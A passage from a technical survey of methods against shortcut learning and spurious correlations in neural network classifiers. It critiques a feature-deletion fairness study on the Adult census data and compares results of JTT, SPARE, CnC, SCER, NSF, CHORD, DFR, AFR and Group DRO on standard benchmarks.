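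$$\text{core: } t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with this shortcut in class $c$ and in the other class. If each class has 500 examples and the shortcut fits 95% of them, the two fractions are 0.5 and 0.45, so the shortcut contributes more than the core feature if its vector is just over 5% longer.

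Within the first few passes through the data, the network then gives different scores to examples that fit the shortcut and examples that contradict it. SPARE, a method based on this result, trains a network for one or two passes, clusters the scores within each class, and samples the smaller clusters more often for the rest of training. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT in the same tests. SPARE can work without group labels, but in these benchmarks the researchers used labelled validation data to choose when to cluster.

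The separation requires a shortcut that is strong relative to the noise and much more common in one class than in the other. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, show what happens when the shortcut is not much easier than the core feature. In one version of their artificial data, each input is +1 or −1, the shortcut is the product of four inputs, and the core feature is the product of ten. The network learns this shortcut well before the core feature, and both JTT and SPARE find the minority.

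In the other version, each rule is the sign of a sum such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$, which a network can learn one term at a time. Here the network learns the shortcut and the core feature together. Qiu and colleagues scored each method by dividing the number of examples in both the inferred and the true minority by the number in at least one of them. Neither method reached 0.5, and giving more weight to the inferred minority did not improve worst-group accuracy. They found the same failure with a harder set of images, and argue that the usual benchmarks favour these methods because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are unusually simple.

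### A linear auditor for the Adult data

In *Fairness is Not Flat*, Rodriguez-Alvarez deletes input features instead of reweighting examples. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression, which is a network without a hidden layer, to the $d$ input features.
2. Delete every feature whose weight is more than twice the average size, so that $|w_j| > \tau = \frac{2}{d}\sum_i |w_i|$.
3. Train a network with a hidden layer on the remaining features.

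On the Adult census data, the rule deleted capital gain because its weight, 23.63, exceeded the threshold of 8.71. A network trained on the remaining eight features reached about 82.7% accuracy if it had at least 16 hidden units.

Rodriguez-Alvarez then changed the records of people with low incomes and measured the *counterfactual flip rate*, which is how often the prediction flipped to a high income. Both networks in the comparison had 32 hidden units.

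| Change to the record | Flips with all nine features (%) | Flips without capital gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A very large capital gain | 100 | 0 |
| Family status set to "husband" | 21.18 | 7.66 |

Rodriguez-Alvarez concludes that deleting the shortcut forced the network to learn fairer features, but the first step doesn't show that the deleted features were shortcuts. It measures only how strongly a feature predicts the label, and a large weight is no evidence that the feature will fail on any examples. JTT and SPARE at least try to find examples on which a cue fails.

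### The threshold depends on the units

As with the coordinates of a representation, rescaling an input feature changes its weight but need not change any prediction.

Capital gains in the Adult data run from 0 to 99,999 dollars, with a standard deviation of 7,385, according to OpenML, a public repository of datasets. Rodriguez-Alvarez does not report how the features were scaled. Suppose capital gains were divided by their maximum, so that they run from 0 to 1. Dividing them by their standard deviation instead would change the weight to

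$$23.63 \times \frac{7{,}385}{99{,}999} \approx 1.75$$

The other eight weights add up to about 15.6 and stay the same. The threshold falls to 3.85, so the rule now keeps capital gain, although the two classifiers are identical.

The features' units may also explain the result of the comparison with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. Rodriguez-Alvarez reports that L1 removed education and working hours and left only "husband", and attributes this to the penalty not taking ethics into account. But L1 penalises a feature that needs a weight of 23.63 much more than a yes/no feature such as "husband", which needs only a small weight. The comparison also tested only one penalty strength.

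Standardising all the features would remove the arbitrary units, but importance would still depend on the measure used. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) applied three measures to one model of the Adult data, and capital gain received 9.9%, 14.0% and 29.9% of the total importance. In the logistic regression, capital gain has 60% of the total weight.

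### Capital gains are income

The label in the Adult data comes from adjusted gross income, according to documentation quoted in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). Adjusted gross income includes capital gains under US tax law, so someone with a capital gain of 90,000 dollars almost always has an income above 50,000, in any state and any year. Capital gain is therefore a core feature that happens to be linear, rather than a shortcut that may fail elsewhere.

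There can still be good reasons to delete capital gains. *Identifying and examining machine learning biases on Adult dataset* (2023) dropped capital gains, capital losses and dividends as data leaks, but its task was to predict wages. If a lender wants to estimate earnings from work, capital gains are a distraction. Whether to delete them depends on the purpose of the prediction, which cannot be determined from the weights of a logistic regression.

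The data make it implausible that standard models rely on capital gain so heavily that they effectively ignore education, as Rodriguez-Alvarez also says. Kohavi and Becker (2014), in *adult*, sort capital gains into five bins. The top two bins contain only 3.4% of the population, 98.7% of whom earn more than $50,000. The lowest bin contains 91.7% of the population, including 79% of the high earners. Predicting a high income for everyone in the top three bins and a low income for everyone else is right 79.7% of the time. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, report 85% for an ordinary logistic regression, so even a linear model has to use other features to do that well.

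### What the flip rates measure

The fall from 100% to 0% under false capital gains is guaranteed, because a network cannot respond to a feature it does not receive. Deleting education would likewise make the network "immune" to false degrees. The original network's response was also mostly correct, because a person who really had such a large capital gain would have a high income. The second network would misclassify many of these people.

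The "husband" result is more interesting because both networks received that feature. But the change does not isolate sex, because turning an unmarried woman into a husband also changes her implied marital status. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), "husband" is one value of a column for family relationships, and sex and marital status have separate columns.

Marriage seems to matter more than gender here. In Kohavi and Becker's counts, 44.9% of husbands and 46.9% of wives earn more than 50,000 dollars, compared with 4.5% of people who have never married. A network could therefore flip many predictions under this test because it associates marriage with income, even if it treated husbands and wives alike. Changing "wife" to "husband" along with the sex column would test gender bias better.

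A network can also have a low flip rate because it rarely predicts high incomes, since fewer people then tend to be close enough to the decision boundary for their predictions to flip. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone would get a perfect 0% on both tests. Rodriguez-Alvarez does not report how often each network predicted a high income, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 21.18% to 7.66% reflects less reliance on "husband". The paper also reports no repeated runs, and two networks can differ just because they started from different random weights.

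There are theoretical reasons to expect the opposite result. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analyses linear models with more features than training examples, which tend to learn the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the only training example has a target of 2, and its core feature and two shortcuts all equal 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 for each feature. Deleting one shortcut raises the other two weights to 1, so the model relies more on the remaining shortcut.

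Khani and Liang also found that removing hair colour made a neural network more sensitive to earrings when it predicted from CelebA photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick. The Adult data have far more examples than features, so the theorem does not apply directly, but a model can still rely on correlated features in place of a deleted one. Deleting a feature therefore does not reliably make a network use better features.

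### Is there a phase transition?

Rodriguez-Alvarez calls the improvement at 16 hidden units a "Capacity Phase Transition", claiming that the data become strictly nonlinear without capital gain. A network would then need enough hidden units to bend its decision boundary before it could learn the fairer features.

Some tasks, such as the XOR rule, need a network of a minimum size because smaller networks cannot represent the rule. But showing a phase transition would require an abrupt change at a particular size that recurs across random starting points and datasets. Small networks also often get stuck during training, so a single run at each size cannot distinguish a lack of capacity from an unlucky run.

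Income prediction without capital gains does not seem to be strictly nonlinear either. Ding and colleagues built a similar task from newer census data, with ten features and no capital gains. Always guessing the more common class was 63.1% accurate, logistic regression 77.1%, and an ensemble of decision trees 79.7%. Logistic regression achieved 84% of the ensemble's improvement over always guessing the more common class.

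The network's accuracy of 82.7% is also only 6.6 percentage points better than always guessing a low income, because 76.1% of people in the data earn at most 50,000 dollars, according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. Naive Bayes, a very simple method, reached 83.9% in 1996, although it could use capital gains and more of the other features.

The flip rates come only from networks with 32 hidden units, so even a sharp jump in accuracy would not show that fairness requires capacity. If a logistic regression on the same eight features had an equally low flip rate under the "husband" override, the low rate would not depend on the extra capacity.

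### A fair test

Rodriguez-Alvarez reports no error rates for men and women, so there is no evidence yet that the method reduces a fairness gap. Accuracy by sex would not be enough. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women, compared with 85% overall, but always guessing a low income would be right for 89.1% of women. The informative measures are how often, for each sex, the model misses high earners and how often it wrongly predicts a high income.

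A proper experiment would train each network many times and compare the deletion with these controls: deleting another strong feature such as education, fitting a logistic regression to the remaining eight features, and running JTT, which Rodriguez-Alvarez compares only on the amount of computation required. It would also include data in which the suspected shortcut stops predicting the label.

The income threshold needs to vary too. Ding and colleagues reconstructed the Adult data with exact incomes for 49,531 people and found that $50,000 was the 89th percentile for women and the 76th for the whole population. When they lowered the threshold to about $25,000, making predictions satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more than it did at $50,000. A deletion that seems harmless at $50,000 could therefore reduce accuracy at a threshold that more women exceed.

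## Reshaping features during training

Deleting an input feature such as capital gain also discards the real information it contains. Other methods keep every input feature and change how the network arranges examples in representation space, so that a waterbird on land ends up near other waterbirds. Most also give rare examples more weight in training, so researchers need extra experiments to show that the new arrangement contributes to any improvement, rather than the rebalancing alone.

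### Neural collapse and misplaced minorities

In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described *neural collapse*, a pattern in networks that continue training long after they classify every training example correctly. The features of all training examples in a class shrink towards one point, the class centre. The centres spread out evenly in an arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two centres, measured from their common average, is $-1/(K-1)$, so two centres lie opposite each other and three form an equilateral triangle. The last layer's weights for each class point towards its centre, so the network in effect assigns each input to the nearest centre.

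The usual measure of how far the classes have shrunk is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of examples around their own class centre, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the centres around the overall average, and $\dagger$ marks an inverse restricted to the directions in which the centres differ. If two classes have centres at −1 and +1 on a line and a variance of 0.25 each, NC1 is 0.125. It reaches zero when every example sits exactly on its class centre.

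A class centre is an average, so the majority largely determines where it lies. On the sheet of paper from the first section, the bird is at ±1 on the vertical axis, and here the background is at $\pm s$ on the horizontal axis. If 95% of birds have their usual background, the waterbird centre is $(0.9s, 1)$ and the landbird centre is $(-0.9s, -1)$. A waterbird on land lies at $(-s, 1)$. Its squared distance is $3.61s^2$ from the waterbird centre and $0.01s^2 + 4$ from the landbird centre, so it is closer to the wrong centre when $s$ exceeds about 1.05.

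In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues tracked collapse on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a version in which 95% of the images in each class had the same type of corruption. On the ordinary photographs, NC1 converged to zero. On the corrupted version, it fell quickly for about 60 passes through the data, while the network learned the shortcut, and then stalled. The network went on to fit the exceptions in the training data but remained inaccurate on new exceptions. These runs lasted 500 passes. Hill and colleagues found that in standard training, collapse comes after the usual stopping point or not at all, so it may matter less for ordinary networks.

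### Supplying the shortcut ready-made

Wang and colleagues' method, ETF-Debias (2024), gives the network a finished version of the shortcut so that it has less reason to learn one.

1. Before training, generate one fixed vector $m_b$ for each value $b$ of the shortcut, with the vectors evenly spaced as in an ETF.
2. During training, attach the matching vector to each example's representation $z$ and classify from both.
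3. In use, replace the vector with zeros, so that the prediction depends on $z$ alone.

The score for class $k$ during training is $w_k^\top z + a_k^\top m_b$. A second loss, with weight $\alpha$, trains the added part to predict the shortcut by itself:

$$L\big(F(z, m_b),\, y\big) + \alpha\, L\big(F(z, m_b) - F(z, 0),\, b\big)$$

Here $F$ gives the scores and $L$ is the usual logarithmic loss. The method needs a shortcut label for every training example.

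The term $a_k^\top m_b$ is a single number for each combination of class and shortcut, and it mainly changes how much each example counts. Suppose this term alone assigns a probability of 95% to the usual class for a background, and $z$ contributes nothing yet. As in gradient starvation, a confident correct prediction reduces an example's effect on the weights. Here that effect is 0.05 for each common example and 0.95 for each exception. Common examples are 19 times as numerous, so the two groups have equal total effect, as they would in balanced data. The supplement to *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* also describes the mechanism as implicit reweighting.

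The results are good, but none are on Waterbirds or CelebA. The most relevant dataset for fairness is Biased FFHQ, where the task is to tell young faces from old ones, and nearly all the young people in the training data are women and nearly all the old people are men. When young men and old women made up 0.5% of the training data, accuracy rose from 53.3% with standard training to 73.6%, compared with 67.1% for the best rival method. When they made up 5%, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 94.0%. The test set contained only young men and old women, so the results do not include accuracy on young women and old men, which is needed to calculate a fairness gap.

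Wang and colleagues also replaced the evenly spaced vectors with random ones, and accuracy fell sharply on all five datasets. Even spacing may have helped only by making the weights $a_k$ quicker to learn, because a linear layer can produce the same numbers $a_k^\top m_b$ from any set of independent vectors. In Biased FFHQ the shortcut has two values, so the ETF is a pair of opposite points. A comparison with ordinary reweighting that uses the same shortcut labels would be more informative, but the two reweighting methods they tested infer which examples are exceptions instead of using those labels.

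### Pulling together examples that differ in the shortcut

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing examples. For an example called the anchor, with representation $z$, the loss is low if $z$ is similar to the representations $z^+$ of chosen "positives" and unlike the representations $z^-$ of chosen "negatives":

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z^\top z^+/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(z^\top z^+_m/\tau) + \sum_n \exp(z^\top z^-_n/\tau)}$$

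All representations have length one, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The ordinary supervised version uses any examples of the same class as positives. If 95% of waterbirds are on water, both images show water in about 90% of random waterbird pairs, so the encoder can make them similar by representing the water. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) notes that same-class positives can create shortcuts this way. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) analyses the failure using the margin between positives and negatives, and adds a penalty called FairKL to counter it.

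Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, solve the problem by choosing the pairs differently. Their method, CnC, needs no group labels for training. It first trains a standard network and uses its predictions to guess the shortcut feature in each image. On Waterbirds, these guesses matched the background for 94.7% of images. The positives for each anchor are examples of the same class with a different prediction, and the negatives are examples of another class with the same prediction. For a waterbird on water, the positives are mostly waterbirds on land and the negatives are mostly landbirds on water. CnC then trains a new network to minimise a weighted sum of the contrastive loss and the ordinary classification loss.

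Zhang and colleagues justify this with a bound. Let $\hat L_{\text{align}}$ be the average distance between examples of one class that differ in the shortcut, taking the largest such average if there are several groups. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{worst}} - L_{\text{average}} \;\le\; R\,C_1 \hat L_{\text{align}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

for each class, where $R$ limits the size of the last layer's weights, $C_1$ how fast the loss can change, and $C_2$ the loss itself. The class has $k$ groups, and $n$ is the size of the smallest. The first term reflects the fact that a linear layer with limited weights has to give nearby points similar scores.

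This guarantee is weak for small groups. With the 56 waterbirds on land, two groups and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is $0.73\,C_2$. If the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound allows a gap of 0.73 even when the groups coincide perfectly. The bound also permits levelling down, because an encoder that maps every input to the same point has an alignment loss of zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of pairs by changing one part of it at a time. Alignment loss is in the original paper's units.

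| How CnC chooses pairs | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, alignment loss | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3 | 6.93 | 61.5 | 3.83 |
| Negatives by class only | 82.2 | 6.22 | 79.2 | 3.45 |
| Negatives by prediction only | 86.1 | 6.67 | 75.0 | 3.37 |
| Full method | 88.5 | 6.02 | 88.8 | 3.00 |

With ordinary pairs, contrastive learning was no better on Waterbirds than standard training, which reached 62.6%. But alignment explains the differences only roughly, because on both datasets the two intermediate versions are in the opposite order from what it would predict. The choice of pairs also changes the training data. The classification loss covers the anchors, positives and negatives, so the network is trained on birds with unusual backgrounds far more often than in standard training.

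A better test of the arrangement compares CnC with a method that only rebalances. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO gives extra weight to the groups with the highest current loss, which requires group labels. When Zhang and colleagues gave CnC the true group labels too, its worst-group accuracy was 90.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for Group DRO. The contrastive loss therefore adds almost nothing on these datasets once the groups are known.

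Reshaping features helps more when the group labels are guessed. CnC's worst-group accuracy was 4.7 points higher on Waterbirds and 7.3 points higher on CelebA than that of JTT, which repeats the training examples the first network got wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a quarter of the shortcut labels on coloured digits with random ones, CnC's worst-group accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 43.6% for JTT.

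### Penalising reliance on a shortcut direction

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, extend Group DRO with a penalty on directions in representation space. Their method, SCER, computes each group's average representation. The shortcut direction $\Delta_s$ is the average difference between these representations across backgrounds within a class, and the core direction $\Delta_c$ is the average difference across classes within a background.

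For a two-class classifier with weights $\beta$, they derive a formula for the error in the worst group:

$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_s - \beta^\top\Delta_c}{2\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a group. Suppose a change of class moves the score by three standard deviations and a change of background moves it by one. The error is then 16% for birds with unusual backgrounds and 2% for other birds. If the classifier stopped responding to the background, both errors would be 7%. The formula assumes that the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance and that the training set has almost no exceptions.

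SCER turns the two parts of the formula into a loss:

$$L_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_s\, r(\Delta_s) - \lambda_c\, r(\Delta_c), \qquad r(\Delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \frac{\beta_k^\top \Delta}{\sqrt{\beta_k^\top \Sigma \beta_k}}$$

The loss does not quite match the theorem, which uses one weight vector instead of an average over the classes. With two classes, the classification loss pushes the two weight vectors in opposite directions. If $\beta_1 = -\beta_2$, then $r(\Delta_s)$ is zero however strongly the classifier relies on the shortcut. The published definition also takes absolute values of the differences between group averages, while the proof keeps their signs. Taking absolute values makes the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) identical. If the code follows the published formulas, the explanation for SCER's results is incomplete.

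SCER needs group labels for both training and tuning. With $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$ set to zero, it is Group DRO, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the penalty. On coloured digits with a 95% reliable shortcut, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. On CelebA, Group DRO reached 89.0% and SCER 91.4%, but the Group DRO figure comes from another paper, so differences in training may contribute to the gap. On Waterbirds, SCER seems to beat Group DRO by 12.6 points (91.2% against 78.6%), but the advantage is only one point in a different setup where Group DRO stops training early.

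The penalty helped most when exceptions were extremely rare. When colour predicted the digit class 99% of the time, Park and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 56.0% for SCER and 38.7% for Group DRO. When they removed one combination of digit class and colour from the training data, the accuracies were 59.6% and 44.1%. Reweighting cannot make up for a group with no examples, but SCER can estimate the effect of colour from the other class. Among these methods, this is the clearest sign that changing how features are arranged can itself help, although the evidence so far comes from artificial images.

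### Inferring the groups from the features

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the misplaced examples to find the groups. Their method, NSF, leaves the trained encoder unchanged and adds a simple transformation after it.

1. Split each class into examples closest to their own class centre and examples closer to another centre.
2. Average the means of the two parts with equal weight to get a neutral centre $C_y$.
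3. Fit a transformation $t(z) = w \odot (z - b) + b$, which rescales each coordinate separately, to bring all examples near their neutral centres.
4. Fit a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from the two parts.

The third step minimises

$$\lambda\|w\| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|t(z_i) - C_{y_i}\|$$

In the sheet-of-paper example, the neutral centres are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the transformation shrinks the background coordinate to zero and keeps the bird coordinate. If the background direction combines many coordinates, the transformation can remove it only by shrinking all of them.

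Li and colleagues prove that the split finds the exceptions exactly if $(2\rho - 1)s^2 > 1$, where $\rho$ is the share of examples that follow the shortcut. The proof assumes the core feature doesn't vary within a class. In practice, a bird that is hard to recognise can also end up near the wrong centre.

NSF has the most direct ablation. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with standard training, 87.9% with the transformation alone, 86.9% with resampling alone and 91.4% with both, which suggests that the transformation and resampling each help. Accuracy was only 74.0% when the transformation was fitted using random groups instead of the inferred ones.

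However, NSF learns the transformation from validation images, and in the Waterbirds validation set half of each bird type already has the unusual background. The version "without resampling" may therefore benefit from balanced data too. The experiments lack a control that fits a new last layer to the same images without the transformation. Balanced backgrounds also mean that $\rho = 0.5$, so the condition in the theorem fails for every $s$. The split must select useful examples on Waterbirds for some other reason, perhaps because the encoder represents birds less clearly against unfamiliar backgrounds.

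*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, which extends NSF with several other pretrained networks. CHORD uses each network to split every class, fits the same kind of transformation for each split, and keeps the misplaced examples that return to their own class. Examples supported by more networks generally appear more often when CHORD fits the new last layer.

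On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.3% with one network to 89.1%. Both versions use the same final transformation, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing better examples for rebalancing. Replacing the splits from all six additional networks with random ones reduced accuracy to 75.3%.

### Comparing the results

The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) with standard training and then with each method, as reported in the method's own paper.

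| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnC | None in training | 62.6 → 88.5 | 47.7 → 88.8 | 58.6 → 68.9 | – |
| SCER | Training and tuning | 69.1 → 91.2 | 62.6 → 91.4 | 63.7 → 74.0 | 66.8 → 76.8 |
| NSF | None | 72.6 → 91.1 | 47.2 → 84.3 | 57.1 → 79.5 | 68.1 → 73.1 |
| CHORD | None | 72.6 → 93.1 | 47.2 → 89.1 | 57.1 → 80.5 | 68.1 → 75.3 |

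The starting accuracies differ by 10 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA, so the final accuracies are easier to compare than the improvements. Li and colleagues list CnC as also needing no group labels for tuning, but their 2025 paper made the same claim about JTT, and the 2026 paper corrected that claim.

The CivilComments results may not be comparable. Park and colleagues report that Group DRO scores 70.6% with a separate group for each identity and 80.4% when all comments mentioning any identity form one group. NSF and CHORD score about 80% in a table that lists Group DRO at 69.9%. Li and colleagues say the group definitions are the same, but a ten-point advantage over a method that uses group labels is surprising.

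Methods that raised worst-group accuracy usually lowered average accuracy. CnC reduced average accuracy on CivilComments from 92.1% to 81.7%, and CHORD reduced it on CelebA from 95.6% to 90.8%.

### Results for groups of people

On CheXpert, where the task is to tell sick patients from healthy ones, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2% and CHORD raised it to 71.4%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to about 82%. These changes probably have less to do with shortcuts than it seems. Only 10% of CheXpert images are labeled "No Finding", so a model that classified every patient as sick would be about 90% accurate but wrong about every healthy patient. Standard training may have produced a model close to that. Lowering the threshold for classifying a patient as healthy could produce a similar improvement without changing the representation, but neither paper tests this.

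*Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tries to reduce diagnostic gaps without demographic labels. It penalises a network when a few coordinates of its last representation dominate the positive class, on the theory that such coordinates mix signs of disease with signs of the patient's demographic group. But spreading activity across more coordinates does not remove a group direction that already involves every coordinate slightly. The skin lesion experiment may also leak data between splits, because it divides the data by image and the dataset has several photographs of some lesions.

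The most encouraging result is in speech emotion recognition, on CREMA-D, a dataset of 7,442 recordings of 91 actors expressing six emotions. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 62.0% to 66.7% when the groups combined emotion and sex, and from 61.5% to 69.6% when they combined emotion and race. It used no information about sex or race, and average accuracy stayed at 77.1%. However, higher worst-group accuracy does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between men and women. Comparing their error rates when they express the same emotion would show whether the gap narrowed.

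## Keeping the features and retraining the last layer

The methods so far try to change the representation. But the encoder may already represent the core feature well, and the last layer may just give the shortcut too much weight. In the sheet-of-paper example from the first section, the last layer gives the background twice as much weight as the bird. Suppose we fit a new last layer to photographs in which each type of bird appears on each background half the time. The background then no longer predicts the label, so its weight drops to zero. This gives the same predictions as projecting the background direction away, but leaves the representation unchanged.

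### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR).

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. From held-out data, take every example of the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
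5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random examples, and average the resulting weights.

The CelebA validation set contains only 182 blond men, so each balanced fit on the full set uses 728 photographs, 182 from each of the four groups. Retraining the last layer on this little data raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Retraining more of the network worked less well on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 93.1% after retraining only the last layer, 90.7% after retraining the last block of layers, and 35.6% after training the whole network from scratch on the same small balanced set.

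Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey to find out what the encoder had learned about birds. A standard network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94.0%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. They also found that a network's score for a photograph was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Many mistakes therefore came from adding a large background score to a correct bird score.

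### Usable features at 0% accuracy

A harder test used coloured digits in five classes, each with its own usual colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on digits with random colours. Standard training reached 94.5% when colour and class were uncorrelated.

| Training digits with the usual colour (%) | Standard training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
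| 90 | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95 | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 77.3 |

When the shortcut was 99.5% reliable, the network misclassified every digit in its worst group, but its representation still contained enough information for a new last layer to classify about four in five correctly.

The result for the perfect shortcut is harder to interpret. Colour alone was enough to classify every training example, so training may not have taught the network anything about shape. Its features can still contain some information about shape, just as a new layer could predict race from the features of an X-ray network with random weights.

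Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on images that show a 0 or 1 above a second picture, which determines the label. As a control, they trained a network on the 0s and 1s alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the second picture. It was 92.1% accurate at telling coats from dresses and 61.4% accurate at telling cars from trucks. When a network had trained on both pictures and the digit always predicted the label, retraining its last layer did about equally well, so there is no sign that it had learned the core feature. When 1% or 5% of the training images were exceptions to this shortcut, retraining did better than the control. The experiment with coloured digits has no such control.

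### Weighting examples by the network's mistakes

DFR needs group labels for the held-out data. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses them only for tuning. It trains a network on 80% of the training data and refits the last layer on the other 20%, with a weight for each example:

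$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gives to the correct label, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much mistakes count. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.05$ gets about 52 times the weight of one in the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. The new last layer $\phi$ minimises

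$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(\phi; x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\|\phi - \hat\phi\|^2$$

where the second term keeps it close to the old last layer, $\hat\phi$. Both stages cannot use the same examples, because a network that fits its training data makes almost no mistakes there.

On Waterbirds, this value of $\gamma$ gives each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although the smallest group makes up only 1.2% of the training images. On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ comes close to balancing the groups, because the group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the worst group. The weight depends only on the label and the predicted probability, so a blond man and a blond woman with the same predicted probability get the same weight. AFR reached 82.0% accuracy in the worst group, while retraining with true group labels on the same held-out data reached about 86%.

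Qiu and colleagues also tested AFR on pneumonia detection, using X-rays from two sources whose images differ in machine-specific artefacts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%. DFR reached only 59.8% on the worst group even with group labels, which suggests that the features may be part of the problem.

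### Balancing groups and minimising the worst loss

Researchers can also balance the groups while training the whole network. They can discard examples from the larger groups (subsetting), draw examples from the smaller groups more often (upsampling), or give more weight to the loss on those examples (upweighting).

Balancing the classes requires no group labels but often makes the groups more balanced too. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set and 5.7% of its blond people. Balancing the classes so that half the examples show blond people raises blond men's share of the data to 2.9%.

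Another option is to choose better examples without knowing the groups. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, train one network to rely on the shortcut and a second to learn what the first misses. The two networks' losses indicate how difficult each example's shortcut and core feature are. Standard training on the 10% of Waterbirds images selected this way improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over training on the full dataset.

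Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. During training, each group has a weight $q_g$, which the algorithm multiplies by $e^{\eta L_g}$ according to the group's current loss $L_g$, before rescaling the weights to add up to one. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's and $\eta = 0.01$, its relative weight grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps.

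Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, which does little if the network can fit every training example, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA to this point, and both standard training and Group DRO reached 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, standard training reached 37.8% and Group DRO 86.7%. The penalty stops the network from fitting every example, so the training objective determines which groups it fits best.

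Group DRO also outperformed upweighting groups by a fixed amount, scoring 88.9% versus 83.3% on CelebA and 77.7% versus 64.8% on MultiNLI. Fixed weights correct for a group's size but not its difficulty. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, but a neural network's loss is not convex.

The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) on the four benchmarks. The figures for DFR, AFR and the other methods come from separate experiments, so differences of a point or two mean little.

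| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 65.9 |
| Training on a group-balanced subset | Training and tuning | 89.1 | 85.6 | – | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 69.9 | 77.7 |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 73.4 |
| DFR | Held-out data only | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 |

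DFR roughly matches Group DRO on three of the four datasets without changing the encoder, so standard training must have learned the core features in these datasets.

### Does retraining undo neural collapse?

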